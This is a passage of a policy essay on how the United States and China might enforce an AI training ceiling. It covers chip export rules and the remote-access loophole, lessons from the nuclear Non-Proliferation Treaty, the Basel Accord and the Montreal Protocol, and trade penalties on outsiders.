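Chips exported to one country can be used by companies in another. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba.

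The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to significant computing power. It also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

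"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is low enough to catch training runs that would exceed a high limit, but a company that stayed below the threshold could still exceed MIRI's proposed low limit in about a month. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres so that a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its order.

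Malaysia has cooperated so far. Its government said that data centres must comply with the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After Washington blacklisted seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand over suspected diversion, Malaysian officials told data centres not to serve them (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026). But this was advice to operators, and Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese customers (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

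The Gulf states could host much larger training runs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, 35,000 chips running at half speed could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about nine months.

Either power could use such a site to break a training ceiling. The simplest clause would bar each party from letting anyone "under its jurisdiction" train a larger model, but the parties could dispute whether that covers a foreign subsidiary that rents chips in Malaysia. The American export rules avoid this problem because they apply according to where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A treaty could use the same test for both countries.

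Violations would still be difficult to detect. American licence conditions give Washington, but not Beijing, information about who uses Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi. If an American company were training a forbidden model there, Chinese inspectors would need the host's permission to enter the data centre. China might reasonably refuse to rely on American reports about American companies, and a ceiling that only one side can check is unlikely to last. To reassure both sides, the host would need to admit inspectors whom both trust, share its customer records and stop a suspicious training run if asked.

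### Parties, helpers and supplier bargaining power

A training ceiling needs the help of chip suppliers and large hosts, but they do not have to join it. The Dutch and Japanese controls worked through national laws and an unpublished understanding, and France helped to restrain nuclear exports while it was outside the main treaty. A host could admit inspectors under a separate agreement with the two powers.

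Such an arrangement is probably the only option for Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as a treaty party, even though TSMC is the world's most important chipmaker. Washington could keep using its export laws and its influence with Taipei, but China would then depend on the United States to secure the main supplier's cooperation.

Suppliers matter less for capability denial, since a group that already has the weights of a dangerous model may need only a few chips to run it. Hosts can help somewhat by checking who rents their computers. Testing standards and crisis rules barely depend on suppliers or hosts, though officials investigating an AI incident may need records from a data centre in a third country.

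States outside the agreement can withdraw their cooperation more easily than they could withdraw from a treaty commitment, and the argument over the MATCH Act shows how pressure can weaken that cooperation. A supplier asked to give up sales for many years will probably want compensation or a share in the decisions. If China accounted for a fifth of ASML's record €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, losing those sales would have cost the company about €2.3 billion in revenue that quarter.

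An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should use this position much more aggressively. It argues that American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, and that other democracies then risk losing their economic and military weight. It therefore recommends that they help the United States in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, and be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses. The essay acknowledges that this threat is well outside what governments now consider acceptable. It also suggests that allies could eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could retaliate if they lost access.

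The threat to switch sides depends on rivalry between the two buyers. If the United States and China agreed on a common limit, China would have less reason to reward a supplier for defying Washington. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could still refuse to sell to either, but they would lose a large part of their income and might damage alliances they rely on for defence. They would also have to act together. The political scientist Victor Cha has proposed that allies treat economic coercion of one as an attack on all, which the USC Center on Public Diplomacy calls "collective resilience". The Dutch appeal to Germany and France is a modest attempt at this.

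Suppliers could more credibly threaten to stop policing sales to third countries. The two powers would need the Netherlands and South Korea to keep chipmaking machines and memory chips away from anyone trying to cross the ceiling, and they could not easily replace that help. A supplier could ask for a vote on the export rules, or for access to inspection results, before agreeing to enforce the rules. It would have more bargaining power before the ceiling took effect than after the two powers had found other ways to enforce it.

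## Treaty, side deals and sanctions: how two superpowers spread the nuclear non-proliferation rules

The United States and the Soviet Union could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by restraining suppliers, but a determined country might eventually make what it could not buy. The superpowers therefore also wanted other governments to promise never to build a bomb. They drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) largely between themselves, and about 190 states now belong to it. The superpowers brought some of those states into the treaty with promises and threats that are not in its text.

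### Two identical drafts

Ireland proposed a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1961. The United States hesitated for several years because it was also considering a nuclear force owned jointly with its NATO allies. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, helped turn American policy towards a global treaty, according to *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman 2021). The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. Once the United States dropped the plan for a NATO force, the two governments could agree on the central rule that states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and other states would not acquire them.

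The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which they chaired together, and submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said the issue was whether nations would agree to "prevent a bad situation from becoming worse". Both drafts left Article III, on inspections, blank. Western European governments wanted their own agency, Euratom, to keep inspecting their reactors, while the Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to do it.

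The two chairmen also planned how to get the treaty past the other sixteen delegations. A note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* describes a lunch two days after they submitted the drafts. The Soviet chairman, Alexei Roshchin, pointed out that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but thought the chairmen could find a way to report it to the UN themselves. Meanwhile, the State Department sent most US embassies in Africa, Asia and Latin America its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which asked governments for support.

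A Brazilian diplomat who took part later said that there had been no negotiations in the committee, because the superpowers arrived with a joint proposal and enough allies to push it through. This is a slight exaggeration, since other governments won several changes before the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

### What the other states won

The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September 1967 the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed making it a duty. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the resulting Article VI to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The article requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline and no number of weapons.

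Article IV recognises a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and tells parties with the technology to help those without it. Governments that did not want to give up the bomb forever also got a 25-year limit on the treaty, after which its parties would decide whether to extend it. The parties could also hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. In return, the states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections that the nuclear powers did not have to accept. The nuclear powers also kept a veto over amendments, so a majority could not rewrite their duties.

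Historians disagree about how much these concessions mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes the treaty as a set of bargains that traded disarmament talks for promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. But *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* finds that negotiators paid relatively little attention to Articles IV and VI. British officials worried more about inspections and NATO's nuclear arrangements. Their files are weak evidence of what Mexico or India wanted, though, since Britain already had the bomb.

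Article VI constrained the superpowers little at first, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Scheinman finds little evidence that steps towards disarmament have led to specific successes against proliferation. Its disarmament promise may have done more to help governments defend at home their decision to sign the treaty than to change what the United States and the Soviet Union did.

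### Who joined and who stayed out

The NPT took effect on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so France and China could join as nuclear-weapon states, but neither did until 1992. France promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a party, while China denounced the treaty. The treaty therefore operated for 22 years without two of the five recognised nuclear powers, but it did not stop China from helping Pakistan's weapons programme during that time.

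Other important states took years to join, often after receiving something extra or settling a local problem.

| State | Joined | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975 | An American threat to cancel nuclear and economic contracts |
| Japan | 1976 | A renewed American promise of defence |
| Indonesia | 1979 | The prospect of civilian reactors |
| South Africa | 1991 | Political change at home, after which it gave up its bombs |
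| Ukraine | 1994 | Money and security assurances in return for giving up Soviet warheads |
| Brazil | 1998 | The end of its nuclear rivalry with Argentina |

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, hasn't joined either, but it has no nuclear weapons programme.

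### One treaty or many separate deals

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) explains this pattern with a model in which the superpowers act as a single buyer of other states' restraint. Each other state has one local rival. Whatever the rival does, a state is better off with the bomb than without it, but both states would be better off if neither had the bomb than if both did.

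Being the only one of the two with a bomb is worth z, less the cost c of building it. A fiercer rivalry means a higher z. The superpowers can offer a reward a for joining, threaten a penalty d for staying out, and threaten another penalty s for joining and then cheating. Inspectors fail to notice cheating with probability q. Two conditions must hold:

- The state joins if a ≥ z − c − d.
- It then keeps its promise if a ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q) − s.

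Suppose z is 10 and c is 4, so the bomb is worth 6. If the penalty for staying out is 2, a reward of 4 is just enough to make the state join. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the penalty for cheating must be 8. The superpowers could cut the reward to 1 by raising the penalty for staying out to 5. But the penalty for cheating would then have to rise to 11, because a state that joined mainly under pressure has less reward to lose by cheating.

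The superpowers must also choose between one treaty and many separate deals. In a simplified example that ignores penalties and the cost of building a bomb, the least reluctant state needs a reward of 1, the next needs 2, and so on. Each deal costs 2 to negotiate, however many states it covers. A treaty has to offer every member the reward that the most reluctant one needs, so a treaty with four states costs (4 × 4) + 2 = 18. Separate deals pay each state only what it needs, but the superpowers must negotiate four of them, so the total is also (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + (4 × 2) = 18.

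| States covered | Cost of one treaty | Cost of separate deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 27 | 25 |

The treaty requires less negotiation but gives most members more than they need. With four states, the first three together receive 6 more than they needed. With five states, combining a treaty with separate deals requires less in total than using either alone. A treaty for the two least reluctant states requires 6, and separate deals for the other three require 18, for a total of 24.

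Some states are not worth including. If each state's restraint is worth 6 to the superpowers, they should leave out the fifth, because they would have to give up 7 for its reward and its deal. In the full model, they also punish a state that stays out, because the threat of punishment lets them offer the others less.

Verdier sorts real countries in the same way. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little reason to build a bomb and wanted American fuel for research reactors, so the treaty alone was enough. South Korea needed more than the treaty. When it tried to buy a plutonium plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country. Verdier classes India, Pakistan and Israel as too difficult to win over.

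The model also explains why the superpowers did not write a promise of defence into the treaty itself. They would have owed it to every member, including the many that would have signed in return for less. India wanted nuclear disarmament in return for signing. If the superpowers had agreed, they could have lost other members, because countries such as Japan and West Germany relied on American nuclear weapons for protection.

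Mexico fits Verdier's model less well than Verdier suggests. A state with low costs is supposed to simply accept the superpowers' offer, but Mexico helped rewrite the treaty for everyone. "Exclusion" is a slightly misleading word for India's position, since the superpowers wanted India to sign and it refused.

### What the ratification record shows

Verdier tested the argument using the dates when countries ratified the NPT. The main test excluded the five recognised nuclear powers and covered 157 other countries, 151 of which ratified. It used a Cox model, which estimates how countries' circumstances affect the rate at which those still outside a treaty join it.

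| Circumstance | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbour | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per head one standard deviation higher | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation larger | −23% |
| American aid per head one standard deviation higher | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

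As the model predicts, countries joined more slowly if they had dangerous neighbours or could more easily afford a bomb. Allies of a superpower joined faster, except in the Rio Pact, the alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Verdier has no ready explanation for this exception. One possible reason is that Latin American governments had negotiated their own treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967.

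The number of countries that had already joined the treaty made no clear difference to whether others joined. Any pressure their signatures put on the holdouts was too weak to show up here, and it probably would not have been enough on its own to make the treaty nearly universal.

In a second test, countries ratified the treaty at only half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. Verdier blames weak enforcement. The main nuclear exporters had stopped coordinating their controls, and the United States had exempted India from sanctions and kept giving Pakistan full military aid until 1990. Iraq, a party to the treaty, hid a weapons programme with 7,000 employees for nearly a decade. Exporters tightened their rules in the early 1990s and the IAEA later gained stronger inspection powers, while Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the treaty.

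The early 1990s also brought the end of the Cold War and of apartheid, so better enforcement was only one possible reason for the recovery. Verdier's reasoning about sanctions is not entirely consistent. In the model, the superpowers should leave fewer states out when sanctions are more burdensome to impose, because they have to punish each state they leave out. Verdier tests for the opposite effect, reasoning that states have less reason to join when nobody punishes them for staying out.

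The result for defence guarantees also needs careful interpretation. NATO was almost twenty years old when the NPT opened for signature, so the United States did not create it to get states to sign. In the data, states with defence guarantees joined sooner, but that is weaker evidence than a record of promises made in exchange for joining.

### Why the superpowers needed each other

Verdier models the superpowers as one buyer and does not explain how two enemies managed to act together. Coe and Vaynman (2015) centre their theory on that question in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They call this cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

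In this account, most governments would rather live without nuclear weapons than in a world where many countries have them, and they will abstain voluntarily if they expect others to do the same. A few want the bomb anyway, and unless someone stops them, the rest may lose confidence that others will abstain. A superpower that pressed such a country alone would risk losing it to the other superpower, where it could turn for protection or technology. The country no longer has that option if the two superpowers collude.

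Voluntary compliance makes enforcement worthwhile for the superpowers because it leaves them fewer states to coerce. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 60 units of effort to them and that coercing one state takes 5. Coercing ten states would take 50 units, which is worth doing, but coercing forty would take 200, so they would do better to give up.

South Africa shows how collusion could work. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, Western governments pressured South Africa, and no test followed. But South Africa continued its programme in secret and built six bombs before dismantling them.

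Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and the data supported their theory. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Earlier research had cast doubt on that. In 2007, for instance, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that the number of parties to the NPT had no clear effect on weapons programmes, but that defence guarantees did. Verdier replied that the guarantees were a central part of the regime, so their success could not count as evidence against it.

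Scholars disagree about why the collusion began. According to Coe and Vaynman, each superpower at first saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons, but changed its mind after France and China became harder to control. Leopoldo Nuti, responding in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), doubts that France and China were the main cause. He puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want a more stable relationship, and on Moscow's fear of a German bomb. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, stresses the superpowers' shared interest in halting "the potential diffusion of power at its most important point".

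Nuti's other objection is more troubling for the theory. Although collusion could make enforcement possible, enforcement was inconsistent because both superpowers were lenient when they had more urgent goals. A Soviet diplomat argued that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension, while one in West Germany could start a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

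### Whether today's rivalry is weakening the regime

Many analysts think the great powers are now less willing to enforce the rules together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and backed UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia's cooperation weakened after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and largely ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia now buys weapons from Iran and North Korea. China has argued since 2018 for easing the sanctions on North Korea, and it has blocked American efforts to put more pressure on Iran.

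The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. The think tank BASIC reports that the conference president circulated four drafts but governments could not agree on what to say about Iran's obligations. BASIC worries that states increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separable, when each was supposed to support the others.

Smaller states can more easily refuse non-proliferation rules when nuclear suppliers compete for customers. Russia, for example, is building reactors in Egypt even though Egypt has not accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections.

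Superpower rivalry may have weakened the non-proliferation regime from the beginning. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that holdouts could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that the regime grew stronger once the United States had no equal. In 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely. The argument also fits the rise in ratifications after 1991 and Gheorghe's view that one great power can restrain the nuclear market better than two.

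Cooperation may still be possible. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) called the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China very dim, but saw no reason to assume they would stay that way. The understanding on Iran that Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 suggests that Washington and Beijing still share some interest in preventing new nuclear states. No other country has become a nuclear power since North Korea's first test.

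### How far the comparison with AI holds

The NPT could achieve much of its purpose without India, Israel and Pakistan because each new nuclear state causes only part of the danger. The same may not be true of capability denial, or of a ceiling on AI training once outsiders can exceed it.

If one holdout is enough to defeat an agreement, Verdier's advice to leave out the most expensive state would be wrong. In the five-state example, restraint by all five might be worth 30 to the great powers, and restraint by only four worth nothing. Paying 24 to include everyone would then leave the great powers 6 better off, while anything they paid to only four states would be wasted. The fifth state could also work this out and ask for more.

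Alliances would also help less than they did in the Cold War. The United States could press South Korea and Japan because it defended them, and the Soviet Union had similar influence in Eastern Europe. Most middle powers with strong AI or chip industries are American allies today, while China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. India is allied with neither the United States nor China. Washington would therefore have to do most of the persuading, and might expect something from Beijing in return.

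The most valuable side deal in the Cold War was often a promise of protection against the other superpower. Moscow could tolerate American guarantees to West Germany because without them West Germany might have acquired its own nuclear weapons. Beijing would have to tolerate a similar arrangement if Washington offered Japan or South Korea advanced AI systems, or help against AI-enabled attacks, in return for respecting a ceiling on AI training. China might prefer that to independent frontier programmes in both countries, but the arrangement would strengthen two American allies.

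A middle power would also be giving up something different. Sweden's interest in the bomb depended partly on what West Germany did, and a neighbour's signature could make going without it easier. South Korea wants AI models that can compete with the best in the world, so a promise from Japan would do little to persuade it. A ceiling that also bound the United States and China would do more. It would be a fairer offer than the NPT, which let five countries keep what it denied to everyone else. The two powers would still be far ahead in the AI that the ceiling allowed, and others might ask for guaranteed access to the best permitted models, much as non-nuclear states asked for reactors. They would be wise to ask for specific dates and numbers, which Article VI of the NPT lacked.

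Nuclear programmes usually take years and need reactors or enrichment plants. Iraq's secret programme shows that inspectors can miss even a large effort, but the superpowers often had time to act together. A data centre big enough to exceed a high training limit is also hard to hide, though satellites cannot show what its chips are computing. Training may take only months, and copying a dangerous model's weights can take much less time and leave no sign outsiders would notice.

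The NPT also had a fairly clear line, because a state either had exploded a nuclear device or had not, though Nuti, in a review in Maddux's forum, points to grey areas such as countries that stop just short of a weapon. A compute limit set in FLOP would be as clear on paper, but it would weaken as methods improved. Capability denial would require governments to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

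A crisis rule does not need a comparable campaign to win members. A testing standard would probably need only the least demanding part of the nuclear method, a common text that governments can adopt because it requires little of them, with technical help for those that lack the expertise.

The NPT was enforced unevenly, and a training ceiling could be too. If the United States came to see India as essential to balancing China, it might overlook an Indian training run above the ceiling, as it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s. China could do the same for one of its partners.

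## Making it costly to stay out: trade penalties and market power

The superpowers brought reluctant countries into the non-proliferation treaty partly by threatening or rewarding them one at a time. Members of an agreement can also put pressure on every outsider at once by changing the consequences of staying out. A US–China agreement on AI might influence South Korea or France this way even if neither accepted its terms.

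### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that some governments voluntarily join treaties that leave them much worse off than they were before. They join because they can no longer return to the situation that existed before the agreement. Gruber attributes this to "go-it-alone power", which a group of states has if its members would gain from cooperating even if nobody else joined.

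Suppose a third country's trade is worth 10 a year without an agreement. Two larger countries then sign one that diverts some of this trade, leaving the third country with 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins. It would prefer the original 10, but the other two have no reason to give up their agreement, so it joins and ends up 3 worse off than before.

Gruber applies this argument to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had signed a trade agreement in 1988, Mexico risked losing exports and investment to Canada, so it could no longer keep what it had by staying out. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, adds that states that can take away the status quo in this way have more influence over the terms of an agreement.

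The United States and China don't have to threaten anyone, but they must gain from the agreement even if a third state stays out. This is a problem for a ceiling on AI training that a single outsider could defeat. If the ceiling is worthless to the two countries without South Korea, South Korea can expect them to abandon the ceiling when it refuses to join.

### How two bank regulators drew in Japan

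A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Banks that hold less capital are more likely to fail but can lend more cheaply, so a government that demands more capital puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad. In the mid-1980s American banks complained about Japanese competitors, which held less capital and were expanding quickly. Talks in Basel, Switzerland, among the main central banks were moving slowly.

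American regulators and the Bank of England then worked out a common measure of capital in about three months. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced it on 8 January 1987 and gave both safety and competition as reasons for common rules. The two sides already had other countries in mind, since the main aim stated in the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) was convergence "among countries with major banking centres". A week later, a member of the British parliament asked whether those countries would follow, and the minister Ian Stewart called the agreement an important advance towards international standards, according to Hansard's *International banking supervision* (1987).

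Japanese banks wanted to grow in New York and London, the most important centres of international banking. If the US and British governments applied their measure to foreign banks, Japanese banks would have to meet a standard that Japan had not helped to write. Japan joined the negotiations in 1987, and the central banks published a joint draft that December. The final Basel Accord of July 1988 required international banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of their loans and other assets, adjusted for risk, by the end of 1992. Twelve countries took part in the accord, and more than a hundred later adopted rules based on it.

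Bryce Quillin disputes the many accounts that treat this as two financial powers coercing a third. He points out that Japan had a large influence on the final draft and that investors saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks. One concession let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, which was very valuable to Japanese banks while the Tokyo stock market was rising, but much less so after it fell in 1990. Japan probably negotiated sooner because of the US–UK agreement, but the agreement did not let the two governments dictate the result. If Quillin is right, Japan may not have been a loser in Gruber's sense.

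### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol set an explicit penalty for staying out. Its parties agreed to ban trade with non-parties in ozone-damaging chemicals and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. They also considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, until experts advised that this was not feasible.

Threats to ban trade are easy to doubt because a ban usually hurts the country that imposes it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because carrying it out would prevent leakage. If the parties had kept buying refrigerators from countries outside the treaty, production would have moved there, and the parties would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. The treaty also limited each party's consumption, defined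 as production plus imports minus exports, so it could not meet its target by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

A ban like this puts more pressure on outsiders as the treaty grows. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 units, and that staying out costs it 1 unit for every tenth of the world market inside the treaty. When members have 20 percent of the market, staying out costs only 2 units, so the country does not join. Once they have more than 40 percent, it does better to join, and its own market adds to the pressure on the next country. Barrett elsewhere calls this tipping. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its ban was likely to matter from the start.

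The treaty had 46 signatories, and its membership grew quickly from 30 parties in 1989. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in 1997, and membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, writes that the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions were so credible that the parties never had to use them. This is slightly too strong, because the treaty required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990, when several large countries were still outside. Payments also helped. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since substitutes were fairly cheap and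 the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones.

A government could avoid the ban without joining, because the parties could exempt a non-party that followed the rules and reported its data. A much smaller group had set a precedent in 1911, when the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia agreed to limit the hunting of fur seals in the North Pacific. According to Barrett's slides in FERDI's *Rethinking climate change governance*, they banned imports of unauthenticated skins to deter new hunters.

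### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs: Overcoming Free-riding in International Climate Policy* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asks whether a trade penalty could also solve the free-rider problem in climate policy. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage and acts in its own interest will charge its polluters only a tenth of the damage they do to the world. If every country did this, given their real differences in size, the average carbon price would be about 12 percent of the efficient one.

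Cooperation without penalties improves this only a little. In a simple version of the model, the only stable groups have two or three members. If ten identical countries form five pairs, the average carbon price rises from a tenth to a fifth of the efficient level. Larger groups are unstable because each new member raises the price every member has to charge, which increases the amount a country saves by leaving. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may have been one of these stable pairs.

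Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members keep their carbon price at or above an agreed target. To make other countries join, members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but a small tariff can benefit a large importer if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. Club members would therefore have a reason to impose the tariff.

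Nordhaus illustrates this with the United States' choice when all other high-income countries have joined and the target carbon price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the gain comes from tariffs that the United States could charge countries that remain outside. As more countries join, this part of the gain shrinks, but those left out lose more.

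Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

| Target carbon price | Tariff | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. In the simple version of the model, cutting emissions four times as much costs sixteen times as much, while a given tariff does no more harm to an outsider. Participation also varied by country. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, but India joined in only 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

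### Retaliation, trade law and the size of the first market

Nordhaus's simulations assume that nobody retaliates, but retaliation can work even against the largest economy. Barrett's 2008 article describes how the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, after the United States lost a WTO case over its steel tariffs. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett also warns that using trade restrictions to enforce an agreement that others think unfair could start a trade war.

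The club's tariff would also break existing trade law, which generally forbids WTO members from charging some members higher tariffs than others. Nordhaus proposes amending the law to allow the tariff and ban retaliation. But the countries facing the penalty would have to agree to the amendment, so the club would first need the broad consent it was meant to replace. Nordhaus admits that linking climate policy to trade puts a valuable trading system at risk.

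A club is also hard to start, because a tariff does little harm to an outsider that sells most of its goods elsewhere. A club with a small market therefore attracts few members and stays small. Nordhaus has no firm answer to how the first members would come together. The penalty might also have to be much higher than 10 percent. In a later model, Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon tax of $100 and a 50 percent tariff on non-members.

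### What makes a penalty credible

For AI, a penalty on outsiders would probably have to meet four conditions:

1. The members control something the outsider needs and cannot soon get elsewhere.
2. Losing it would cost the outsider more than following the rules.
3. The members are better off carrying out the penalty than quietly dropping it.
4. The outsider can end the penalty by changing its conduct, but not by joining and then cheating.

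Trade penalties and market power would add little to crisis rules, which require little from outsiders. A testing standard could meet the conditions fairly easily. The United States and China could bar untested AI models from their markets, wherever the developers were based. Mistral would then have to run the tests to sell to American companies, even if France had signed nothing. Washington would have its own reason to enforce the rule, since an unsafe model could harm American users. As in the Basel case, other governments might then want a say in designing the tests. A developer that sold mainly in its own country would face much less pressure.

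A training ceiling could copy the Montreal Protocol's import ban. The clause might read: "Neither party shall permit anyone under its jurisdiction to buy access to a model trained above the limit." This would reduce leakage, because a South Korean company that exceeded the ceiling could not sell access to the model to American or Chinese customers. Companies bound by the ceiling would probably support the ban, which would make it more credible. But AI services are harder to stop at a border than goods like refrigerators, and customers in Europe or India could still buy access to the model.

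Import bans are less useful for capability denial. A company that gives away a model's weights may not need foreign customers, and terrorists can download the weights without buying anything. A penalty also has to deter the company before it releases the weights, because afterwards the company cannot undo the harm by complying, and the United States and China may lose interest in a punishment that no longer protects them.

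### Refusing to sell chips, cloud access and models

The United States and China could put more pressure on outsiders by jointly refusing to sell them AI chips, cloud computing and access to advanced models. The best chips are mostly American, so China would contribute mainly by withholding Huawei's chips and Chinese models, which a country could turn to if only Washington refused.

If the United States and China refused to supply chips and models to countries outside the agreement, they could persuade most middle powers to accept a high training ceiling today. Few of these countries could exceed the ceiling soon, so they would give up little by complying, while their businesses would lose a great deal without foreign AI. Similarly, in Nordhaus's climate club, a small tariff is enough to get countries to join when the carbon price is low. But as a country approaches the ceiling, complying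 means giving up a model it could build, and it may by then have enough chips and good enough models of its own to manage without American or Chinese ones. The penalty may therefore weaken as countries become able to exceed the ceiling, which is when it is needed.

Countries could keep using models whose weights are already public, which would limit the pressure from a cutoff. South Korea and the Netherlands could also retaliate by using their positions in the chip supply chain. A complete cutoff would take customers away from American and Chinese companies and disrupt Washington's alliances. Barrett observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, so other governments might take a threat to delay new chip deliveries more seriously than a threat to cut off everything.

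Trade law would be another obstacle, since it restricts export bans as well as discriminatory tariffs. The two powers could invoke its national security exception, but their case would look weak if they allowed exports of the same chips to any country that signed the agreement.

### A state that wants a military advantage

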